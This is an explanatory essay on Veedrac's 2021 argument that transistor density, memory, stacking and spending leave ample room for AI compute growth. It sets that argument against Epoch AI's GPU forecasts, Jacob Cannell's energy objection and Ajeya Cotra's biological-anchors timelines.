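# Veedrac's argument from hardware progress to AI progress and timelines

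## What did Veedrac set out to show, and against whom?

"Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress" is a long essay about how much further computer hardware could improve. Veedrac, a pseudonymous author, posted it in late 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often write about artificial intelligence. Veedrac argues that neither the laws of physics nor manufacturing costs will soon stop the growth of the computing power available to AI, but gives no date for human-level AI.

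Hardware progress mattered to AI in 2021 because neural networks, the trainable programs behind modern AI, tended to get better as researchers made them larger and used more compute (arithmetic operations) to train them. The best-known case was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Such results led some writers to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that networks keep gaining general abilities as their size, data and compute grow. If that is even partly right, the supply of compute helps determine how fast AI improves. In a retrospective, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac recalls that by 2021 readers had had a year to absorb GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was still a year away.

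### Transistors and Moore's law

A transistor is an electrical switch. Its gate switches on and off to control the flow of electrons, according to MIT Technology Review. A modern processor consists of billions of transistors wired together on a piece of silicon. Manufacturers build them on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then cut the wafer into chips.

Every two or three years the leading firms bring in a new process that packs the parts closer together. The industry calls each generation a node and names it in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but the names aren't measurements. On the "3 nm" node, the half-pitch of the tightest parallel wires (half the distance from one wire to the next) is 12 nanometres.

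Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, described the trend in a 1965 paper, "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits". Moore reasoned that adding a few components to a simple circuit barely changes what it costs to make and package, so each addition lowers the cost per component. Past some point, faults become so likely that the cost of discarded chips outweighs this saving, so the cost per component is lowest at that point. Moore put it at 50 components in 1965 and judged from four data points that the number had been doubling about once a year. Moore expected that rate to hold for at least ten years, which would multiply the number by about a thousand, and forecast 65,000 components for 1975.

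People now usually state Moore's law as a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years. Veedrac uses it to mean a doubling of transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, because the size of a chip is a commercial choice. The A14 processor in Apple's iPhone measures 88 square millimetres. NVIDIA's A100, a large processor for AI, measures 826, and the Cerebras CS-1, which uses most of a wafer as one device, measures 46,225. A company can therefore put more transistors on a chip by making it larger, without any improvement in manufacturing.

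### Density, speed, energy and price

Density is only one measure of better hardware. Speed, in the narrow sense, is how many times a second a circuit can switch. Energy efficiency is how many operations a chip performs per joule. Price-performance is how many operations a dollar buys, and most AI forecasts rely on it because laboratories budget in dollars. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, observed that people making predictions about AI often assume hardware will keep getting cheaper at about its usual rate, and thought the assumption worth checking from time to time.

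These quantities can move apart. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) accordingly tracks computing performance, memory size, memory bandwidth, power consumption and release price as separate trends. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations side by side. Engineers designed GPUs for video games, and AI developers took them up.)

Price-performance is also hard to measure. Veedrac compares two old graphics cards, NVIDIA's GTX 285, launched at $359, and AMD's HD 4770, launched at $109. In theory, the NVIDIA card could do only 74% as much arithmetic per second, yet the hardware site TechPowerUp rated its performance at 183% of the AMD card's. Per dollar, the NVIDIA card was about 4.5 times worse by theoretical arithmetic but only 1.8 times worse by rated performance. Veedrac thinks such quirks average out over decades but dominate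 the figures over a few years.

Density is steadier, though buyers don't value it for its own sake. One LessWrong reader doubted that it mattered for parallel calculations, where price-performance seemed to be the only relevant measure. Veedrac replied, in a comment collected in *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*, that density affects both price and the speed of communication. If a model is spread over too many machines, or too much of it is kept in memory outside the processor, the hardware spends most of its time waiting for data.

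The clearest case of two hardware trends coming apart is the end of Dennard scaling. Moore's early papers dealt only with density and did not mention the electrical behaviour of circuits, as *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* points out. In the mid-1970s Robert Dennard worked out why smaller transistors should also be better ones. Suppose a new generation shrinks every length by a factor of 1.4, which halves the area of a transistor, and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to

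capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, the square of the voltage falls by a factor of about 2, and the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor therefore uses half the power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip runs 1.4 times as fast and no hotter.

Chipmakers got these gains through the 1980s and 1990s, until they could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and if designers set that threshold too low, current leaks through the transistor while it is off. At a constant voltage, each smaller, faster transistor draws as much power as the old one did, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat per square millimetre. To avoid this, designers gave up most of the extra speed. James writes in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* that physical limits ended the simple relationship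 between a transistor's size and its performance. Since then, transistors have become only marginally faster with each node, while manufacturers have continued to pack them more densely.

Veedrac takes this as a warning that an exponential trend based on physical scaling can end abruptly. But some kinds of computing were affected more than others. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, carries out instructions one after another. Engineers have no simple way to speed up that sequence with extra transistors, so they used many of them to add processor cores. Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing*, attribute today's reliance on multi-core processors and GPUs, and the rise of specialised chips for machine learning, to the approach of such physical limits. Training a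 neural network can be split into many calculations that run at the same time, so it can use twice as many transistors even if none of them is any faster.

### The pessimistic view

According to Veedrac, believers in Moore's law were a minority by 2021. Predictions of its death were an old joke, but some came from people who were hard to dismiss. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, told reporters at the CES electronics show in 2019 that "Moore's Law has finished." He said the law used to deliver a tenfold gain every five years and now delivered a few percent a year, perhaps a doubling in a decade.

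In the words Veedrac quotes, Huang does not say what had been growing. Tenfold growth in five years means doubling every eighteen months, faster than the usual figure for transistor counts, so Huang may well have meant overall performance. If so, both could be right, Huang about performance and Veedrac about density.

The industry's own forecast looked like stronger support. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which sets out how far chipmakers expect their devices to shrink, projected a half-pitch of 12 nanometres in 2022, falling by 2 nanometres with each node to reach 8 in 2028. After that, the dimensions of logic, the circuits that calculate, would stop shrinking. The roadmap expected the transistors to reach a minimum useful size, even though it expected that printing tools could produce finer features. One reason such a minimum exists is quantum tunnelling, in which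 electrons pass through a barrier that should stop them. MIT Technology Review put the limit for a silicon gate at seven nanometres, below which a transistor in its "off" state could turn on by itself. The roadmap's 2022 edition kept the same date. *Predicting GPU Performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, quotes its expectation that scaling would "slow down and saturate around 2028".

The roadmap is weaker evidence of a wall than it first appears, though, because it forecast that density would keep rising after 2028, with manufacturers stacking devices vertically once they could no longer make them smaller. It listed yield (the share of chips that work) and cost as the main concerns.

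Cost was already a worry. A new chip factory, or fab, could cost as much as $20 billion, and the price rose with each new node. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the industry, planned to spend $100 billion on expansion over three years. By the time of GPT-3, AI developers had also used up the easy gain of moving from one or a few machines to a whole datacenter of existing hardware. Further gains had to come from better chips or from bigger, more expensive datacenters, and only a few companies were willing to pay for models of that size.

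Together, these points suggest that chip progress has stalled and will soon reach a limit, that buying many more chips is uneconomical, and that scaling therefore cannot drive AI much further, "certainly not soon, and possibly not ever". Veedrac calls this the natural implication and sets out to refute it. Neither Huang's remark nor the roadmap's forecast goes that far. Veedrac assembled the position from separate complaints and quotes no one who holds all of it, so the essay is better read as a reply to general pessimism about scaling than to a particular opponent.

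### Veedrac's four claims

Veedrac first responds to the supposed stall in hardware progress, claiming that the data show much stronger device scaling than Veedrac had expected before looking at them. Veedrac argues that transistor density has grown robustly for decades, that performance on AI work should rise with it, and that related measures such as the bandwidth between chips have mostly kept pace. Veedrac admits one large exception: DRAM, the main working memory of computers, had become expensive and was no longer improving at its old rate.

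Veedrac claims that devices could in theory become much smaller and more tightly packed than stated physical limits often suggest. The roadmap already allows for substantial short-term growth, and stacking circuits in layers might add orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI later summarised Veedrac's position as a 20- to 100-fold improvement in transistor density, depending on how well such stacking works.

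Veedrac answers the objection about cost by arguing that there are plausible ways to make chips much more cheaply even if devices stop shrinking, and that if those fail, the capital and motivation exist to scale up anyway. This argument is hard to refute because it holds even if every new manufacturing technique fails, as long as somebody is willing to pay.

Last, Veedrac claims that physical limits place no effective bound on the potential size of AI systems. This answers "possibly not ever", but leaves open whether anyone will build systems anywhere near as large as physics allows.

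Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If density stopped improving in 2028, a rich company could still buy ten times as many chips. But at a constant price they would cost ten times as much, and no budget can keep growing tenfold for long. Higher spending can sustain scaling through a gap of some years in hardware progress, but Veedrac's case for decades of growth depends on better or cheaper devices.

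Veedrac also concedes that Moore's law will end, and that it might do so soon or suddenly. In Veedrac's view, its long record sets only a default expectation, and anyone who announces the end should have better grounds than those behind the earlier false alarms. This much hedging irritated at least one reader, the commenter jacob_cannell, who sided with Huang and the roadmap and wanted to bet against the essay but could not work out what the bet was.

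Veedrac granted the hedging, defended it as legitimate uncertainty, and supplied something firmer:

- business as usual until about 2028, when the roadmap has 3D stacking take over;
- AI performance growing roughly in proportion to transistor density multiplied by clock frequency, barring major changes in chip design;
- some new memory technology displacing traditional DRAM, probably within the decade;
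- AI systems whose size depends on the money people spend, with physics not yet the constraint.

Veedrac's outlook to 2028 matches the roadmap's, although the essay introduces the roadmap as pessimistic. The two views differ on whether the end of transistor shrinking is bad for AI.

Veedrac explicitly declines to put a timeline on the expectations in the essay's section on economics. In an end note, Veedrac regrets not covering energy efficiency, which readers then discussed in the comments, and photonic computing, which uses light to do arithmetic. Omitting energy efficiency is a serious gap because the argument relies on density, and since the end of Dennard scaling, packing more transistors into a chip also produces more heat.

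The essay also offers little argument that more compute would produce better AI. Veedrac largely assumes this and asks how much compute the world could make and afford. The question comes up in the discussion of funding, but only as a condition, where Veedrac says that investment on a huge scale could flow into AI models "should they show sufficiently impressive capabilities". A reader could therefore accept everything Veedrac says about hardware and still expect little from AI, because they think making networks larger will soon stop helping, or reject all of it and expect a great deal from better algorithms on existing chips.

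## Why did Veedrac think hardware had so much room to grow?

Veedrac starts from a graph of the transistor density of leading chips over 50 years, based on data from Wikipedia. It shows density doubling every 2.5 years "with shockingly little deviation", even though transistor designs changed several times and machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light arrived many years late. Veedrac took this as evidence against the common belief that Moore's law had already slowed.

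### Checking the trend

The figures Veedrac gives with the graph are inconsistent. Veedrac puts the total gain at more than 30 million times, which is about 25 doublings over 50 years, or one every two years. But doubling every 2.5 years would give only 20 doublings in that time, a gain of about a million times. Veedrac also says density had grown about 300-fold since May 2000, when MIT Technology Review reported that the industry faced problems with "no known solutions". That is about eight doublings in 21 years, or one every 2.6 years.

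The discrepancy affects whether Moore's law slowed after 2000. If the total was 30 million, density must have grown 100,000-fold before 2000, doubling about every 1.7 years, and Moore's law had slowed a good deal, as people said. If the 2.5-year figure is right, the pace was about the same before and after 2000.

An independent dataset indicates that the 30 million is almost certainly the mistake and that Veedrac's claim of a steady pace still holds. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made in each year from 1959 to 2013. Its fitted curves put density in 1972 at roughly 100 to 200 transistors per square millimetre. Thirty million times that is 3 to 6 billion, several times what Veedrac expects even for 2028. Veedrac's retrospective puts Apple's M1 chip at the top of the graph, with 227 transistors per square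 millimetre, evidently a slip for 227 million. From 1972 to the M1's release in late 2020, density therefore grew by a factor of one or two million in about 48 years, doubling every 2.3 or 2.4 years.

Burg and Ausubel themselves doubt that the pace was steady. When they fitted two exponential stages, density doubled every 17 months until 1972 and every 33 months afterwards, so the big slowdown came at about the point where Veedrac's graph begins. A series of S-shaped waves fitted better. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly at all for three years or more, which is a good reason to distrust a trend measured over only a few years. Burg and Ausubel also found that transistors had been shrinking more slowly since 2000, but their modern data come from Intel alone, whereas Veedrac follows whichever company leads. The waves are poor evidence of where density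 will stop, because a simpler version of the model, with two waves, levels off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre, and NVIDIA's GPUs had five times that density by 2021.

The time between nodes is also increasing, according to a slide in Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). Density can still grow as fast if each node brings a larger gain, but chipmakers have fewer chances to catch up after a poor node.

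### From transistors to performance

Density matters to AI only if chips can put the extra transistors to work. Veedrac had no chart of arithmetic speed and used video games instead, comparing two NVIDIA cards, the GTX 590 from 2011 and the later RTX 3090. The newer card has 9.4 times the transistors and runs games 5.4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale that is three quarters of the growth in transistors:

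log 5.4 / log 9.4 ≈ 0.75.

At that rate, 20 times the transistors would give about 9.5 times the performance. Veedrac warns against relying on the exact number, which comes from a single pair of cards. Veedrac argues that neural networks should scale at least as well, because their calculations are more regular than a game's and have fewer bottlenecks.

Theoretical arithmetic speed follows transistor counts more closely. Veedrac found that most GPUs performed 500 to 1,000 operations per second for each transistor, with no clear trend among expensive cards. In Epoch AI's later data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, the number of transistors doubled every 2.68 years and the peak speed of the top GPUs doubled every 2.69 years. This supports Veedrac on peak speed, but whether a program reaches that peak depends largely on memory.

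### Why memory stalled

DRAM prices fell and capacities grew exponentially until around 2010, when both stagnated. The cause is the capacitor in each memory cell, which holds charge on a pair of surfaces. This charge is proportional to the surfaces' area, and a cell needs a certain amount to keep its data reliably, so a capacitor that takes up less room on the chip has to be taller. Halving the width of a cylindrical capacitor means doubling its height to keep the same surface area, which makes it four times as slender. Veedrac cites projections of capacitors 100 times as tall as they are wide. A process that needs exponential growth in one dimension to shrink another can't go on for long, and Veedrac didn't expect the problem to resolve itself.

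GPU makers had still increased the memory on their cards about tenfold in ten years, roughly in line with transistor density. This was getting expensive because memory prices had stalled. The 16 gigabytes on AMD's RX 6800 XT would have cost about $210 at retail, on a card that sold for $649. One reader estimated that a core of Amazon's Graviton 2 processor cost about $5 and the memory assigned to it about $12. Veedrac concluded that memory was more likely than transistor density to slow progress in the short term.

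Veedrac answered that memory doesn't have to use capacitors. It could use anything that a circuit can switch between two states and read back, and its switches can be slower than those in logic because a chip uses only a little of its memory at any moment. SRAM already avoids capacitors by using transistors, but it takes more space. Veedrac's example of an alternative is NRAM, in which electrical forces push carbon nanotubes together to close a switch or apart to open it. Its developer, Nantero, expected to store 640 megabits per square millimetre in each layer. Micron's forthcoming DRAM stored 315, so most of the promised gain would come from stacking layers.

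Veedrac imagines an eight-layer NRAM die covering a Cerebras wafer-sized processor and says it would hold 240 terabytes, which is another arithmetic error. Eight layers, each storing 640 megabits per square millimetre over 46,225 square millimetres, would hold about 237 terabits, or 30 terabytes. That is still some 740 times the processor's 40 gigabytes of SRAM, so the error doesn't undermine Veedrac's point. Veedrac said that most such technologies fail and did not predict that NRAM in particular would succeed, but thought it "all but inevitable" that something would replace DRAM.

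### How densely could transistors pack?

Veedrac calls the physical estimates rough. They start from NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, current in 2021, which had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre. The roadmap implied about a billion by 2028, or 20 times as many. Part of that gain was already available, because the M1 was more than four times as dense as the Ampere chips. The density implied for 2028 was only about 4.4 times that of the densest chip on Veedrac's graph.

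Stacking circuits offers much more room for growth. If each layer is 40 micrometres thick, a block 4 millimetres high can hold 100 layers. With a billion transistors per square millimetre in each layer, a block 30 millimetres long and wide would contain about 10¹⁴ transistors, which Veedrac estimates is 50 times as many as the largest Cerebras device. Veedrac points out that Intel was already selling flash memory with 144 layers. Flash is easier to stack, though, because most of its cells are idle at any moment, while 100 layers of working logic would all give off heat.

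Even this block would waste material. It contains about 2×10²³ silicon atoms, or two billion for each transistor. DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms, as the physicist Richard Feynman noted in a 1959 lecture. Veedrac's 2028 transistor has a square footprint about 120 atoms on each side. If engineers could build it in a cube of that width, and allowed ten times the volume for wiring and power, it would need about 20 million atoms, a hundredth of the number per transistor in the block. Veedrac knew of no specific technology that would do this.

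| Design | Transistors per mm² of chip area | Gain over a 2021 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere | 5×10⁷ | 1 |
| Flat chip, 2028 | 10⁹ | 20 |
| 100 such layers | 10¹¹ | 2,000 |
| Same block, cubic transistors | 10¹³ | 200,000 |

These steps multiply, which Epoch AI overlooks when it summarizes Veedrac as expecting a 20- to 100-fold improvement in density. The 20-fold figure is right for flat chips. The 100-fold figure appears to be the last step alone, since Epoch AI attaches the condition about wiring and power to it, but Veedrac applies that factor to a device already 2,000 times as dense as a GPU. The summary also overstates Veedrac's confidence by describing the whole range as likely achievable. Veedrac expected the 20-fold improvement and included the rest to show what is physically possible.

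### How large could a computer be?

A developer can also build a bigger machine from more chips, if the chips can exchange data fast enough to train one model. Tesla had just announced a supercomputer, Dojo, whose chips connect mainly to their neighbours. A square of 25 chips forms a tile, and each tile can send 9 terabytes a second across each of its four edges. Tesla planned to join 120 tiles. If they formed a grid of 12 by 10, ten links would connect one 6 by 10 half to the other, with a combined capacity of 90 terabytes a second. The A100, by comparison, could exchange 0.6 terabytes a second with other GPUs.

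Neural networks suit this layout because they are computed in layers, each passing its results to the next. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each could run on roughly one tile and send its output to a neighboring tile, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Veedrac then imagines a model 1,000 times as large on 100 times as many tiles. It might have only ten times as many layers, so each would occupy about ten tiles, which is still a small cluster.

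Longer distances wouldn't make training impractical either. Light takes about 10 microseconds to travel through 2 kilometres of optical fibre. A delay that long at every layer of a 1,000-layer network would add 10 milliseconds to each pass. A training run with a million successive steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, would take less than six hours longer.

Veedrac ends with a thought experiment about how far hardware could go. Suppose two neighbouring neurons in a brain take 1/200 of a second to communicate. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, a little less than the radius of the moon. Two phones in space, each simulating a neuron and linked by laser, could therefore be hundreds of kilometres apart and still communicate faster than the neurons. By this estimate, a silicon computer would have to be about the size of the moon before its size put it at a disadvantage to the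 brain.

The 1/200 figure is unreliable. Veedrac derived it from a belief that neurons fire 200 times a second on average, but accepted a reader's correction that the average in the cortex is far lower. A firing rate also isn't a transmission delay. But even a delay of one millisecond would allow a machine 300 kilometres across, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. The argument leaves out what such a machine would cost and how anyone would power it. Veedrac accepts that "limits of practice and limits of insight" remain.

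### Epoch AI's ceiling

Epoch AI's forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, looks much less optimistic. It predicts that GPUs of the current kind will stop improving between 2027 and 2035.

In the model, a GPU's speed depends on the size of its transistors and the number of its cores, the small processors that work in parallel. Together they account for 95% of the variation in speed across the dataset (on a logarithmic scale). Epoch AI extends both trends until they reach a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at between about 3 nanometres and 0.7 nanometres, which is not much wider than a silicon atom. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores become too simple to perform well. The median date is 2030 for the transistor limit and 2033 for the core limit. After that, speed levels off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

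The RTX 3090 already reached about 3.5×10¹³, so the forecast leaves room for a roughly 3- to 30-fold improvement. Veedrac's 20-fold gain for flat chips is within that range. The two differ over what comes next, but Epoch AI's model isn't evidence against Veedrac on that point, because it excludes 3D chips. It also excludes tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks.

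The dates are less certain than they look. Epoch AI measures transistor size by the nanometre figure in the name of the manufacturing process, which it concedes "seems to be a made-up term", and then applies an atomic limit to it. It justifies this by saying that the names have closely tracked the smallest real dimension of the transistor. When it ran the same model on typical GPUs instead of the best ones, the plateau moved to between 2032 and 2044 and was at a higher speed. Epoch AI considers that version an overestimate.

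### The energy objection

Jacob Cannell, the reader who wanted to bet against the essay, argued that counting transistors missed the main constraint on GPU designers, who were already limited by energy. Cannell said that NVIDIA couldn't sell a 3-kilowatt consumer card, and that raising the RTX 3090 to 350 watts had been "a big deal". If a chip has twice as many transistors and each uses as much energy as before, more of them must stay switched off at any moment. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

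Much of the energy goes into moving data along wires, and shrinking components helps less with that. In a later discussion, Cannell explained that halving the width of everything on a chip fits four times as many transistors in the same area, but at best doubles the density of wires leaving the chip. The energy needed to move a bit a given distance stays the same. Stacking logic makes the heat problem worse.

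Veedrac replied that Cannell was treating a steep trade-off between power and performance as a fixed limit. Doubling the power of a top desktop GPU far less than doubles its performance, and halving the power reduces it only slightly. NVIDIA sells the same chips in laptops, where they run on less power and do more work per joule. A designer with twice as many transistors can therefore run them all more slowly and still get more performance overall.

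An idealised calculation shows how much a chip could gain from running more transistors at a lower speed. Under the power formula behind Dennard scaling, if the voltage is lowered in proportion to the clock speed, power falls with the cube of that speed. A chip with twice the transistors and the same total power could then run each at 79% of its former speed and do 1.6 times as much work. With 20 times the transistors, it could do 7.4 times as much. But that would require cutting the voltage by almost two thirds, and leakage limits how far the voltage can fall. Veedrac conceded that this kind of gain "would quickly vanish in the face of exponential trends", and claimed only that current GPUs hadn't used it up.

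Veedrac and Cannell also disagreed about the cost of electricity. Cannell estimated that power and cooling made up about 25% of the cost of running a new RTX 3090, and half for an older card. Veedrac thought the cooling estimate was too high for large datacenters, and expected hardware to remain the larger expense through the 2020s. Veedrac conceded that energy might become the larger expense after that, but said a rich enough buyer could get more of it. Veedrac's example of what a $10 billion project might buy was a machine of 100,000 Cerebras wafers, which would need about as much power as the largest solar plants of the time could supply.

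Later estimates suggest that Cannell's objection is strongest against the more distant possibilities. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) calculates the maximum operations per joule for conventional silicon chips, counting the energy lost in wires as well as in logic. Its central estimate is 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time, and is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would be more than enough for a 20-fold gain in density, but far too little for the 100-layer block, which would have 2,000 times the transistors of a 2021 GPU in the same area. Even at the efficiency limit, running them all at today's speed would take about ten times as much power per square millimetre. Veedrac's proposed coolant channels through the chip might remove the heat, but the owner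 would still have to pay for the electricity.

Physical limits leave room for more improvement. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about three million times as energy-efficient before reaching that minimum, assuming ten erasures per operation. Getting anywhere near the minimum would require something other than today's chip technology.

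Cannell later wrote a long post, *Brain Efficiency*, about what such limits would mean for AI. If the brain is close to the practical limits of computation, matching it will use up most of the improvement left in hardware, leaving little for a rapid advance beyond human ability. In a retrospective, Veedrac calls the post technically excellent but says it "overstates the domain it applies to".

The dispute also produced a testable forecast. Cannell gave a 65% chance that ordinary GPUs and similar chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about 100 times as many. Oddly, Veedrac was more pessimistic, replying that density alone wouldn't quite grow tenfold by then and that energy efficiency improves more slowly than density. But Veedrac was setting aside changes in chip design, which Cannell was counting on. Cannell expected better transistors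 only to double efficiency, and circuits specialised for multiplying low-precision numbers to improve it by a further factor of five.

Four years later Veedrac tried to grade the forecast, using an estimate from Anthropic's AI model Claude. Efficiency had risen about 2.9 times for 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer arithmetic, and Claude extrapolated this to roughly 8 times by 2028. That looks a little high, since the same rate of growth would give between 5 and 7 times during 2028. Both estimates fall short of ten. But they compare efficiency within the same number format, while chipmakers have been moving more of the work to shorter numbers, which take less energy to process. Cannell had expected much of the gain to come from low-precision arithmetic, so the forecast could still prove right if an operation on shorter numbers counts as a full operation.

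## What does more hardware imply for when advanced AI arrives?

Cheaper computing brings advanced AI closer only if more computing makes AI more capable. Veedrac's essay mostly assumes this. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3.

### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, which was 117 times as many as GPT-2. Branwen had suspected that returns would be shrinking by that size, but GPT-3 kept to a curve that researchers had fitted to much smaller models:

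loss = 2.57 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%, so a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss to 1.24.

GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen's explanation is that a model first learns easy patterns such as spelling. Only something like understanding can remove the errors that remain, such as writing about a dead character as if he were alive. With enough varied text, memorising every case takes up more of the network than learning the general rule.

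According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, they can produce more sophisticated behaviour just by training ever larger networks. In a weaker version, which Branwen attributes to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a mind, and compute helps them search. If the weaker version is true, nobody can use a hardware forecast to predict when advanced AI will arrive without also guessing how long that search will take.

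Even the strong version leaves open how much ability a model gains from a given drop in loss. Branwen asked what a model would gain from another 30% reduction and answered, "I don't know." The essay also describes ways the idea could have failed. For instance, training might have needed more text than exists, or abstract thought might have needed a different kind of network.

In the comments, Veedrac made the more cautious claim that AI systems seemed to "keep buying relevant cognitive abilities as they scale". Veedrac concluded that a long hardware roadmap meant developers would keep scaling "until the trick stops working or we hit AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities). This argument gives a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't estimate how much compute AGI would need.

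### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had proposed such amounts in a report she shared in September 2020 under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method looks for the first year in which

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ operations required.

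Spending is what a developer will pay for one training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much more each operation achieves than it did in 2020, so the requirement on the right is the one for 2020 methods.

Nobody knows how much computation advanced AI requires. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount is enough, and made six estimates of that amount. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

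| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network with a brain's processing power, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As short horizon, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
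| Long horizon | As short horizon, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The "horizon" is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. This is clear at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company, and computation during the wait counts towards training. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that the combined estimate gives appreciable probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

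Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off at about a million times their 2020 level. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. Spending would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until one training run cost 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

These inputs gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought AI need only automate AI research, which would then speed up everything else. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked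 much too conservative.

### How much of the forecast depends on hardware?

Cotra's price forecast relies less on Moore's law than it seems to. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series by an electrical engineer, breaks down how she thought price-performance might improve 144-fold in about 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning another 6. The remaining factor of 8 comes from prices falling as designs change less often, which lets manufacturers spread development costs over longer production runs. A slowdown in Moore's law would therefore limit improvements in transistors but help lower chip prices. One of Veedrac's readers similarly argued that existing fabs could keep producing chips cheaply once nobody had to pay to develop better ones.

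The millionfold ceiling is harder to defend. The central estimate for conventional silicon leaves room for about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. Jacob Cannell estimated that electricity and cooling make up a quarter of the cost of computing on a new graphics card. If that share holds for computing generally, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would lower the cost of an operation only 800-fold at constant electricity prices, even if the chips became free. A millionfold reduction would require much cheaper electricity or a different kind of hardware.

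Hardware progress matters for Cotra's later dates. The blogger nostalgebraist called her model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law continues, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Figures from that dispute put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 34% with no hardware progress, 52% with a gain of about 860-fold, and 78% on Cotra's own assumptions. Each extra tenfold gain in hardware adds only about six percentage points, because the model spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude.

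Accepting Veedrac's argument doesn't bring Cotra's dates forward, because she had already assumed decades of hardware growth. It makes that assumption easier to believe.

### Why Veedrac would not give a date

The engineer who wrote *Transformative AI and Compute* asked Veedrac for compute forecasts that could improve on Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time. Veedrac doubted they would help, since the predictions would "detach from any strict timeline" around 2030, and before then possible spending varied by more than any likely gain in hardware.

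Veedrac also argued that if scaling current networks to roughly the size of a brain provides most of what transformative AI needs, long-run hardware progress doesn't matter, because developers will reach that scale without it. If scaling doesn't provide most of what is needed, Veedrac argued, there is no known amount of compute to aim for, and so no milestone to put a date on.

The first half moves too quickly from the size of a network to the computation needed to train it. Cotra's three horizon anchors all assume that a network with a brain's processing power is enough, yet their median estimates for training range from 10³² to 10³⁷ operations. By her corrected figure, a dollar bought nearly 10¹⁸ operations in 2020, so $10 billion would have bought about 10²⁸. That matches the lifetime anchor but is a ten-thousandth of what the short-horizon anchor requires. Even if brain-sized networks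 suffice, training one could still require decades of hardware progress.

How many decades depends on what else is improving. At Cotra's rates (taking 2.5 years for algorithms), a developer who is short of compute by a factor of a thousand would wait this long:

| Inputs still growing | Wait | Wait if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar only | 25 years | No end |
| Also algorithmic efficiency | 12 years | 25 years |
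| Also spending | 8 years | 11 years |

A halt in chip progress delays advanced AI by a few years if budgets are growing quickly, but doubles the wait once spending reaches its limit. Long-run hardware forecasts are therefore most useful in the cases Veedrac's dilemma leaves out, where the requirement is too high for a spending boom to meet but not so high that it is irrelevant.

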